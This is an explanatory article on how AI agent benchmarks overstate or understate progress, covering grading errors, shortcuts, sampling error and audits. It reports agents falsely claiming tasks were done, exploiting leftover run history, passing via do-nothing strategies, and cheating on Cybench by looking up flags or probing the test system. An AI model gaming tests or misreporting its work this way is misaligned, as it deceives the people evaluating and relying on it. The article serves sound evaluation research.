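# Stress-testing AI agent benchmarks: inflated scores, brittle success and the "illusion of progress"

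## What an agent's benchmark score measures and what the "illusion of progress" claim says

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a chat program. For example, it can book a flight by opening the airline's website, filling in the form and paying, whereas a chatbot would only explain how. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a test of whether the agent completed it. The main score is usually the success rate, the share of tasks on which the agent passes the test, generally from one run per task.

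Agents' success rates on benchmarks have risen fast. On OSWorld, which tests tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, agents went from about 12% to 66.3%, which left them about 6 points behind people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. VentureBeat reported a rise from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026 on WebArena, which uses simulated websites. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs of reported faults in Python software, scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

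Some researchers doubt that agents have improved as much as benchmark scores suggest. This doubt is named after *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), in which Xue, Qi and colleagues re-tested web agents. People who repeat it often conflate the claim that scores are too high with the claim that the improvement over time is not real. The two claims need different evidence, because scores can be far too high even when the improvement is real.

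### From instruction to verdict

Every agent test has the same parts. Someone writes an instruction and a criterion for success. The agent works in an environment, which may be a live website, a copy of one, or a sealed-off computer. A scaffold (also called a harness) is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The run produces a transcript of everything the agent did and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, then decides whether the agent completed the task.

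A single task can involve several steps. In one that Xue and colleagues used, the agent has to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on KBB, an American car-pricing site, and sort them by highest price.

The grader's verdict can first differ from real success because of the task's instruction. This one is precise, but others leave out something the grader will check. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found this problem. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

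The score also depends on the environment. If KBB redesigns its filters, a grader written for the old page may look for a button that no longer exists. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a similar problem in OSWorld, where website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

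A benchmark score measures the model and its scaffold together. Xue and colleagues stopped the open-source agents after 25 steps to save money, so an agent that needed 30 steps to find the right menu would have failed because of the limit. Such choices can change scores greatly. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. It scored 95% after the company's staff fixed faults in the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold.

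On the Mercedes task, OpenAI's browser agent Operator mistakenly set the year filter to 2001–2012 instead of 2004–2012, an error a careful grader should catch. An agent may also take a shortcut, which is a way to pass a task without using the skill it is meant to test. For example, it may look up an answer in a search engine when the test is about navigating a website. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

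The last step is deciding whether the agent succeeded. Its closing message is a poor guide to this; as Anthropic points out, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Another task from Xue and colleagues was to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, on the used-car site CarMax. The agent Browser Use reported a list of cars "near Kentwood" that included one in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and one in Murrieta, California. This run would pass if the grader relied on the message and fail if it checked the screenshots.

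For the Mercedes task, Xue and colleagues' automatic grader is a language model that lists the requirements in the instruction, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. Its written rules count Operator's exact mistake, filtering for 2001–2012 instead of 2004–2012, as a failure. A looser grader could easily miss this, because older cars tend to be cheaper, so with the list sorted by highest price the first screen might look the same under either filter. But the rules are also strict enough to fail an agent that types all the requirements into a search box, even when every car on the screen fits, because a search cannot guarantee that every result will.

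Zhu and colleagues reduce all these points to two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Shortcuts and impossible tasks break task validity, while graders that are too lenient or too rigid break outcome validity. Of the ten widely used agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Such flaws inflate some scores and deflate others.

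### A wrong score, the wrong tasks, or a fragile success

Critics use the word "inflated" for three situations that call for different repairs.

The simplest problem is a wrong score, where the grader's verdicts do not match what the agent did or could do. This happens in the airline section of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. Because the grader checks only that the booking data stay unchanged, Zhu and colleagues showed, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Each of these is an unearned pass, a task marked as completed although the intended work was not done. The remedy is to repair the task or the grader and recalculate the score.

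A score can also be correct but rest on unrepresentative tasks. An agent may really have completed 70% of a benchmark's tasks, but those tasks may be a poor sample of the work people have in mind when they read the figure. Better grading can't fix this, because the tasks themselves have to change. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models of all kinds and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The creators of 12.3% of the benchmarks had drawn their questions only from sources that were easily to hand, and another 27.0% had done so in part. The paper gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions may be accurate and still not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

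Finally, a score can be correct and come from suitable tasks, yet fail to hold under small changes. Suppose an agent sorts the Mercedes listings correctly, then fails when KBB replaces its year menu with a slider, or when the user writes "priciest first" instead of "sort by highest price". A perturbation is a deliberate change like these that leaves the task solvable and its correct result the same, and robustness is how well the agent's success holds up under it. Consistency, a separate property, is whether the agent gets the same outcome when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate hides both. An agent that always passes the same 60 tasks out of 100 has the same expected score as one that passes every task six times in ten, but a user could plan around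 only the first agent's failures.

Whether a fragile success counts as inflation depends on what people use the score to claim. A failure on a reworded task doesn't weaken the claim that an agent can complete the tasks as written, but it does weaken the claim that the agent can do that kind of work. Much of the disagreement about agent benchmarks is over which of these claims a score supports, and the publishers of scores seldom state either one.

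### The sampling error of a success rate

Even a flawless benchmark gives only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger set of possible tasks. If the success rate is p and the number of tasks is n, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

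With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%. With 300 tasks, the standard error is 2.9 points and the interval is about 44% to 56%, so tripling the number of tasks cuts the uncertainty by less than half. At a success rate of 80%, the margins are somewhat smaller, at 7.8 points either way with 100 tasks and 4.5 points with 300.

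The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because their standard errors combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Xue and colleagues tested agents on 300 web tasks, and the two best scored 61.3% and 56.3%. If these scores are treated as independent, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too wide to tell which agent is better. Miller recommends comparing two agents task by task, which usually shrinks the margin because agents tend to find the same tasks easy. Related tasks widen the margin, because results on ten tasks from the same website are not independent. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

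These margins matter for ranking neighbours on a leaderboard, but they are too small to explain the large rises. A rise from 40% to 80% on 100 tasks has a margin of about 12 points either way, so chance alone does not produce it. The margins also don't account for the faults described above. *New Report* (2026), an announcement of a statistical guide to AI testing from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the test. But the calculation assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble that universe. If its creators picked whatever was convenient, the true error can be much greater than the reported one.

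In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmark creators used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Level inflation and trend inflation

Level inflation is the amount by which a score exceeds the agent's ability on the tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. Trend inflation is the amount by which a rise in scores exceeds the rise in ability. If a score S is ability A plus level inflation I, then the change in S is the change in A plus the change in I, so inflation that stays the same does not add to the rise in scores.

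Scores on a benchmark might rise from 40% to 80%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The inflation figures below are invented for illustration.

| Inflation, earlier → later | Ability, earlier → later | Rise in score | Rise in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 10 points | 30% → 70% | 40 points | 40 points |
| 10 → 30 points | 30% → 50% | 40 points | 20 points |
| 10 → 0 points | 30% → 80% | 40 points | 50 points |

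In the top row, both scores are too high, but the whole gain is real. In the middle row, only half of the gain is real. The bottom row shows a case that critics rarely mention, in which maintainers repair a lenient grader between the two dates and the published scores therefore understate the improvement.

A constant defect can inflate scores by different amounts at different dates. Suppose a grader passes every real success and also wrongly passes one failed run in five. An agent with a true ability of 30% then scores 44%, and an agent with a true ability of 70% scores 76%. The real gain is 40 points, but the measured gain is 32. The inflation falls from 14 points to 6 because the better agent has fewer failed runs for the grader to pass by mistake. This kind of constant flaw therefore makes progress look slower than it is. For scores to exaggerate progress, something has to get worse over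 time. For example, newer agents may find shortcuts that older ones missed, or contamination may increase, meaning that more benchmark questions or answers leak to the model through its training data or a live search.

### The argument, premise by premise

The phrase "illusion of progress" is older than language-model agents. The statistician David Hand used it in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), a paper about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. On each of ten data sets, he compared the best published method with linear discriminant analysis, a simple technique from the early days of the field. Linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common category, and in most cases more than 90%. Hand argued that the remaining gains were so small that differences between test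 data and real problems could outweigh them. Reported gains for agents are larger, running to tens of points, but the worry remains that an advantage on the test may not hold outside it.

Applied to agents, the claim can be set out as follows.

1. Agents' success rates have risen.
2. A success rate matters only as evidence of ability on the tasks the benchmark stands for.
3. Part of the success rate comes from something other than that ability.
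4. That part has grown.
5. Therefore the rise in success rates overstates the rise in ability.

Published scores are enough to establish that success rates have risen, and nobody in the debate disputes it.

The claim that a score matters only as evidence is a rule for interpreting scores, and no experiment can prove it. It rests on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test result supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a version for agents, in which a score supports a claim about an ability only if success required that ability. Researchers often don't check whether it did. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that the field mostly reports benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A score could arguably have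 value of its own where the benchmark's tasks are themselves work that somebody wants done, but few benchmarks are like that.

Audits help show whether part of a score comes from something other than the ability being measured. An auditor can read transcripts, have people re-grade the runs, or enter an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. Shao and colleagues define the quantity to measure as the score with a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Measuring this difference requires a second run with the shortcut closed, or another defensible comparison. Finding an open shortcut is not enough, because the agent may never have used it. Perturbation tests count as evidence here only if the ability being measured includes coping with the change. When any of this evidence covers agents from a single date, it concerns level inflation.

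The conclusion depends entirely on the premise that the unrelated part of the score has grown, which is the hardest premise to support. Testing it requires taking the same measurement on older and newer agents. A finding that a 2026 agent exploits its grader does not show growth unless someone has also checked the 2024 agent. Rabanser and colleagues compare models released over 24 months and find that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. But reliability is a separate quantity from accuracy, so the accuracy gains could still be genuine.

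Even if the conclusion held, it would not mean that there has been no progress. The statistician Jerome Friedman made this point in his reply to Hand, *Comment* (2006), where he granted that researchers often oversell new methods but added that some of those methods may still be important advances. The extent of any overstatement has to be measured.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure level and trend inflation separately. It compared the results of SWE-bench's automated grader with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written reference fixes, so METR expressed both sets of results relative to how those fixes fared. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score (level inflation) and rose 9.6 points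 a year more slowly (trend inflation). METR is less confident in the trend figure and calls it only suggestive.

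## Shortcuts and lenient grading in web-agent tests

In early 2025, developers of web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, mostly reported results on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. OpenAI and the makers of the open-source agent Browser Use both reported success rates close to 90%. In April 2025, Xue and colleagues argued that these figures were substantially inflated because the tasks were too easy and too alike, an agent could solve many of them with a search engine, and the automatic grader passed runs that human graders would fail. They built a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and had people grade six agents on it. Four completed only about 30% of the tasks.

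### A search agent that clicks once

WebVoyager modified tasks from an older collection called Mind2Web and used a language model to write more in the same style. Xue and colleagues suspected that many of these tasks needed hardly any navigation. To check, they built a deliberately crude agent that writes one Google query, opens one of the results, and looks for the answer on that page. It does nothing else on the website, such as filling in a form or setting a filter.

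The researchers drew 100 WebVoyager tasks from across the 15 sites and graded the search agent's runs by hand. The agent completed 51 of them. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web it completed 22, succeeding on nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 61% for WebVoyager and 14% to 30% for Online-Mind2Web, so chance does not explain the difference.

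The meaning of the 51% depends on what WebVoyager is supposed to test. If it tests navigating websites, about half of its tasks have a shortcut. If it tests getting a user the right answer, a Google search is a reasonable method, and the result mainly shows that the tasks are easy. The result doesn't show that Operator or Browser Use took the shortcut, only that they could have. Measuring the shortcut's effect on their scores would require running the same agents on the same tasks with search engines blocked, which Xue and colleagues did not do.

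### How the 300 tasks were chosen

To build the new benchmark, the researchers drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web and checked whether each still worked. Of these, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions because websites had changed their structure or removed features. The researchers then discarded tasks that were ambiguous, no longer worked, or were on websites that block automated visitors.

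The final set has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of these, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from its smaller successor, Mind2Web-Live, and 75 are new tasks on high-traffic sites. One task is to find the FedEx Ground rate for a 3-pound package between two zip codes. Another is to find the top-rated hotel in Manhattan for four guests and the fastest public transport from there to LaGuardia Airport. The researchers sorted the tasks by how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium ones took 6 to 10, and the 74 hard ones took 11 or more.

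Leaving out sites that block bots makes the benchmark easier than the web that users face. Because live websites keep changing, the researchers also promised to replace broken tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. That keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from 2025 and 2026 may not be based on exactly the same tasks.

### Six agents, graded by people

Each run started on a specified website, and the prompt prohibited the agent from using Google because the aim was to isolate navigation. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives success rates in percent. The leaderboard site Steel lists success rates by difficulty for five of the agents. Operator's medium and hard figures are calculated from the averages that Xue and colleagues report.

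| Agent | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 83.1 | about 58 | about 43 |

On average, success rates fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Even Operator, the best of the six agents, often got details wrong. Filtering and sorting mistakes made up 57.7% of its errors, and navigation mistakes made up 19.6%.

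The most quoted result is that SeeAct, a simple agent from January 2024, did as well as three newer ones. Xue and colleagues ran SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E on the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they were comparing scaffolds. The differences were under 3 points, with a margin of error of about 7, which suggests that a year of work on open-source scaffolds had brought no measurable gain on these tasks. The comparison doesn't rule out that the agents of 2025 were better than SeeAct was in January 2024, when it had to run on an older model.

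The two best agents, Operator and Claude 3.7, did improve on the others. Anthropic's agent went from 29.0% with Claude 3.5, an October 2024 model, to 56.3% with Claude 3.7, released the following February. The tasks and human grading method were the same, and the 27-point gain is far outside the margin of error. Longer runs may account for some of the two leaders' advantage over the open-source agents, which had to stop after 25 steps. Claude 3.7 was allowed 50 steps, and Operator worked for up to 44 minutes.

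Retellings of the study tend to leave out this gain. Careerflow, which now does the benchmark's official human grading, still writes in *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* that every agent except Operator scored near 30% and that none of those beat SeeAct. That account omits Claude 3.7, which makes the field look more stagnant than the full results do.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Six agents on 300 tasks produce 1,800 runs, which is a lot to grade by hand, so Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, the automatic grader described in the previous section. In one task that shows how WebJudge works, the agent has to find the most recent full-time US jobs in medical health and safety that ask for one to three years of experience.

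1. **Key points.** A language model reads the task and lists its explicit requirements. Here they would include full-time work, the field, the years of experience and the country. WebJudge's instructions also treat words such as "most recent" as a requirement to use the site's sort function.
2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
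3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's clicks and keystrokes, and returns "success" or "failure".

WebJudge never receives the agent's final message, which can be false. On the jobs task, Browser Use did not sort the listings, yet its final answer began "Here are the most recent full-time medical health and safety jobs". WebVoyager's own grader, a language model, receives the final message and the screenshots but not the list of actions, which is the most direct evidence against such a claim. Xue and colleagues identify these false claims as a main reason why WebVoyager's grader passes failed runs. They suspect that this contributed to the high scores on WebVoyager, including Browser Use's, which came from that grader. Microsoft found in 2026 that a newer model it tested on Online-Mind2Web also "often claims success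 without actually finishing", and added a self-check that the agent must pass before it can stop.

Long runs are also harder to grade. WebVoyager's grader takes in every screenshot, which can overload the model, while an earlier method called Autonomous Evaluation looks only at the last screenshot and misses what happened before. Both agreed less with human graders as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement held up fairly well even at 80 steps.

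With OpenAI's o4-mini model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on an average of 85.7% of runs across the six agents. With the same model, Autonomous Evaluation agreed on 79.5% and WebVoyager's grader on 78.7%, though the WebVoyager figure leaves out SeeAct, which returns no final answer to grade. With GPT-4o, the three graders agreed on 83.6%, 79.4% and 73.9%, respectively.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they sound. Browser Use failed 70% of its tasks, so a grader that marked every run as a failure would agree with people 70% of the time. WebVoyager's grader, using GPT-4o, agreed with them on 71.3% of those runs.

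An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a grader scores too high or too low. Human graders scored Operator at 61.3%, while WebJudge scored it at 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. Changing only the grader's model, with the same runs and procedure, moved the score by 13.5 points, well over twice the gap between Operator and Claude 3.7.

### How often automatic graders are wrong

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested graders more broadly. It compared the verdicts of 12 language-model graders with expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents based on four models, across five web benchmarks. No grader had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each one passed were failures.

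Hand-written rules had higher precision, at 83.8%, but they failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful (55.9% recall). On WebArena, for example, the Claude 3.7 agent's success rate was 55.1% when graded by the experts but 30.8% under the rules. Automatic grading can therefore understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. Xue and colleagues later tested WebJudge on the same runs. When it used o4-mini, its results were similar to those of the rules, with 82.0% precision and 47.8% recall.

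The most useful figure for measuring inflation is the false-positive rate, the share of failed runs that a grader passes. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured it against human labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, using two sets of runs by Microsoft's small web agent Fara-7B. WebVoyager's grader passed 45% of the failures in one set and 60% in the other. WebJudge passed 22% and 40%. Their own grader, the Universal Verifier, passed 1% and 8%, but it also failed nearly a third of the real successes.

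A newer model mostly made WebVoyager's grader stricter. When Rosset and colleagues switched the grader to GPT-5.2, its false-positive rate on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of real successes it marked as failures rose from 24% to 44%. Lenient grading also occurs beyond websites. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a similar grader in three other environments and found that it passed 15% to 28% of failed runs. The paper's own method cut this to 5% to 14%, but left 18% to 30% of the runs without a verdict.

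Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. When a second expert labelled some of the runs in Lù and colleagues' study, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. When Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they had missed a mistake. Some disagreements are about what counts as success. If a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, Rosset and colleagues lean towards counting the task as done, because they think most users mainly want the table. A grader that enforces every stated requirement would mark it as a failure.

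### How much of the gap is inflation

Operator scored close to 90% on WebVoyager and 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web. The gap of nearly 30 points isn't a direct measure of inflation, because several things differed in the second test. The tasks were harder, people did the grading, the agents were told not to use Google, and Xue and colleagues ran the agents themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. Their study doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

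Rosset and colleagues provide data on part of this. They took runs by two agents on both benchmarks, recorded the verdicts of each benchmark's own automatic grader, then regraded the runs with the Universal Verifier. The scores are in percent.

| Agent | Grader | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Benchmark's own | 90.6 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5 | Universal Verifier | 71.0 | 48.6 | 22.4 |
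| Fara-7B | Benchmark's own | 74.6 | 32.2 | 42.4 |
| Fara-7B | Universal Verifier | 37.9 | 15.8 | 22.1 |

For GPT-5, about 22 points of the 29-point gap remain when one grader judges both sets of runs. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the tasks, probably their difficulty, and the rest comes from WebVoyager's grader being more lenient than WebJudge. For Fara-7B, each accounts for roughly half of the gap.

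The table also supports the charge that WebVoyager scores were too high. Regrading lowers GPT-5's score by about 20 points and Fara-7B's by about 37. These drops probably overstate the inflation, because the Universal Verifier is too strict. Correcting for this is difficult because the verifier's error rates come from Fara-7B's runs and don't seem to carry over to GPT-5. Applying them to GPT-5 would put its true success rate on WebVoyager above 100%.

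The lenient grader also narrowed the measured gap between the two agents. GPT-5 led Fara-7B by 16 points under WebVoyager's own grader and by 33 under the Universal Verifier. As the previous section explained, a constant flaw like this inflates the weaker agent's score more. If older agents are generally weaker, WebVoyager's grader would have made progress look slower than it was. So the evidence for level inflation on WebVoyager is good, but it doesn't establish trend inflation and may count against it.

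A better experiment would run two agents, released a year apart, on tasks from both benchmarks, with the tasks matched by the number of steps a person needs. Each agent would attempt every task twice, once with search engines available and once with software blocking them, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. The same people would grade all the runs without knowing the agent or condition, and each benchmark's own grader would judge the same runs.

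The difference between the automatic and human verdicts would show how much grading inflated scores, and the difference between the open and blocked runs would show the effect of the search shortcut. Any remaining gap between the benchmarks would reflect the tasks themselves. Comparing the older and newer agents on each measure would show whether inflation had grown.

The cost would be modest. Using 300 tasks from each benchmark would produce 2,400 runs. Careerflow charges $3,500 to grade 300 runs, so human grading would cost about $28,000 at most.

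### Online-Mind2Web in 2026

The 2025 results are now far out of date. Human graders find that the best agents complete nearly all Online-Mind2Web tasks, including the hard ones.

The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind Online Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading. Since July 2026 it has outsourced the human grading to Careerflow. More than one trained reviewer judges each run before a further quality check, according to *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* (Kohli, 2026). Careerflow says it has no stake in the outcome, although the companies whose agents it grades pay its fees.

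Many of the published scores come from other sources. A chart note in Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), the announcement of one of the leading agents, identifies who graded several of them.

| Agent | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | People, for the official leaderboard |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People, through the OSU NLP Group and Careerflow |
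| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Its developer, with its own automatic grader |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, by an undisclosed method |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, a competitor, using the official guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase, with its own automatic grader |

Only the top two have official human grading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* states that the model worked from screenshots alone, but it doesn't name a grader. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 also appears in a tester's endorsement on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page, rounded to 84%. In *Online Mind2Web*, Jain (2026) claims 100% for the agent Blink. Careerflow did the human grading for that result, but the ranking on its own page doesn't include Blink.

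The secondary lists may be unreliable. Careerflow's ranking gives the agent ACT-2 exactly the scores that its predecessor ACT-1 received in 2025, which looks like a copying error. Steel lists the agent TinyFish at 90%, while Browser Use's comparison has it at 81%.

The automatic scores are hard to compare with the human ones, partly because WebJudge has become less accurate on newer agents. Its average error in the original study was 3.8 points. Steel lists later cases in which people scored Yutori's first Navigator at 78.7% and WebJudge scored it at 64.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use got 69.0% from people and 57.3% from WebJudge, and Claude 4.0 got 61.0% and 47.7%. Claude 4.5 scored lower with people (55.0%) than with WebJudge (59.3%), so the two methods rank the Claude models in opposite orders. In the other three cases WebJudge's scores were 12 to 14 points too low, which makes progress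 look smaller.

One reason to replace WebJudge is that agents now work differently. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, explains that Browser Use's agent writes code and extracts data without displaying it, so a grader that relies on screenshots may treat a correct answer as made up. In response, Browser Use built a grader that can investigate a run, and aligned it with human verdicts. This is sensible, but it means the company's 97% comes from a grader it designed alongside the agent.

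The best human-graded score has risen from 61.3% to more than 97% since 2025, so a lenient automatic grader can't explain the improvement. Better scaffolds explain part of it. GPT-5 scored 32.0% and 42.3% with two different scaffolds on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, and 62.0% with a third in tests by Rosset and colleagues. Müller says Browser Use's biggest gain came from letting the agent write Python code instead of only clicking and typing. Improvements like these are progress in what agents can do, but not in the underlying models.

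Overfitting is harder to rule out. The tasks have been public since 2025, and although the OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on them, developers can still tune an agent to these 300 tasks. Müller acknowledges this risk. His company had a coding agent repeatedly test and revise the browser agent, and he spent most of his time on the results rejecting fixes that worked only for particular tasks. The company held some tasks back from this process and also saw gains on older data sets. This evidence is reassuring, but it comes from the developer, and an independent test on new tasks of the same difficulty would be more convincing. Müller also says that many companies drop tasks they consider impossible before reporting a score, which raises the score without any change in the agent.

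Even with these doubts, at least half of the rise is probably real. Otherwise, tuning and dropped tasks would have to account for more than 18 of the roughly 36 points gained under human grading. The original study, done when the benchmark was new, had already found a 27-point gain between two Claude models under human grading.

Online-Mind2Web still distinguishes the current leaders from the agents of 2025, but it can no longer rank the leaders. Hark's 97.7% and Yutori's 97.3% correspond to 293 and 292 of 300 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Differences in grading can exceed that margin. Yutori's own evaluation put Navigator n1.5 at 94.5%, almost 3 points below the official result. Some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault. Müller attributes Browser Use's failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and pages that have changed.

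Yutori describes the benchmark as essentially solved, and Müller wants harder tasks, such as extracting 1,000 products and comparing them across several platforms. Developers have started moving to other benchmarks. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (August 2026) reports as its headline result a partial-credit score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, which leaves more room to tell agents apart.

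## Unearned passes and correct work marked wrong

Faulty grading also occurs outside web-agent benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues checked many kinds of agent benchmarks for task validity (an agent needs the intended skill to solve the task) and outcome validity (a pass means the agent solved the task).

### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

The researchers started with 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won awards at academic conferences. They wrote a checklist based on the known problems with these benchmarks and their own experience of building benchmarks, with parts on tasks, grading and how creators report results. They then scored ten of the benchmarks, giving a point for each item the benchmark satisfied. All ten fell short on reporting, in addition to the flaws in tasks and grading mentioned earlier.

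Much of the checklist consists of routine precautions. Benchmark creators should clear away data left over from earlier tasks, keep the reference answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. Online-Mind2Web deliberately uses live websites, so it fails this last item. Creators should also supply a program that solves the tasks, to prove that a solution exists, and investigate odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those may have a shortcut. A grader that searches a reply for the right phrase must also check whether the phrase is negated, for example by a "not" in front of it.

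The errors that the audit measured vary widely in size.

| Benchmark | Work it tests | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | An agent can score 100% without completing any task |
| τ-bench, airline section | Customer service | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on known security flaws | Repairs removed 33 points of overestimation |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Scores overstate correct code by 31 points |
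| WebArena | Tasks on simulated websites | Scores are 5.2% too high |

The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench show what an agent could score without doing the work, not what real agents scored. But on τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Small scoring errors can also change a ranking, because neighbours on a leaderboard are often less than a point or two apart. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing SWE-bench Verified's tests without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks. They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

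The audit covers scores that are too high in more depth than scores that are too low. Its examples of underestimation come mostly from other researchers, one of whom found that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. This may be partly because underestimation takes more work to find. Auditors can easily enter an agent that does nothing and check whether it scores points, but to find correct solutions that a grader rejected, they have to read the failures one by one.

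### Agents that pass without doing the work

A shortcut inflates a score only if agents take it, and *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how often they do. The researchers ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a collection of "capture the flag" challenges. Each one requires the agent to find a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges come from past competitions, and people have published solutions to them.

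The agents had internet access, and in the baseline condition their instructions did not forbid looking up the answer. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent searched online for a published solution or flag, or probed the test system for it. General research into a technique did not count.

In the baseline, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but they cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). The solve rate, which counts only passes without any sign of cheating, was 26.1%. Of the 22 models, 21 cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 had the most inflated score, with only two clean passes out of ten.

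Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. NIST reported it in about 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues defined cheating to include probing the test system, and judged web searches by their purpose, whether or not they turned up a solution. Many evaluators also tell agents not to cheat, but the baseline included no such instruction.

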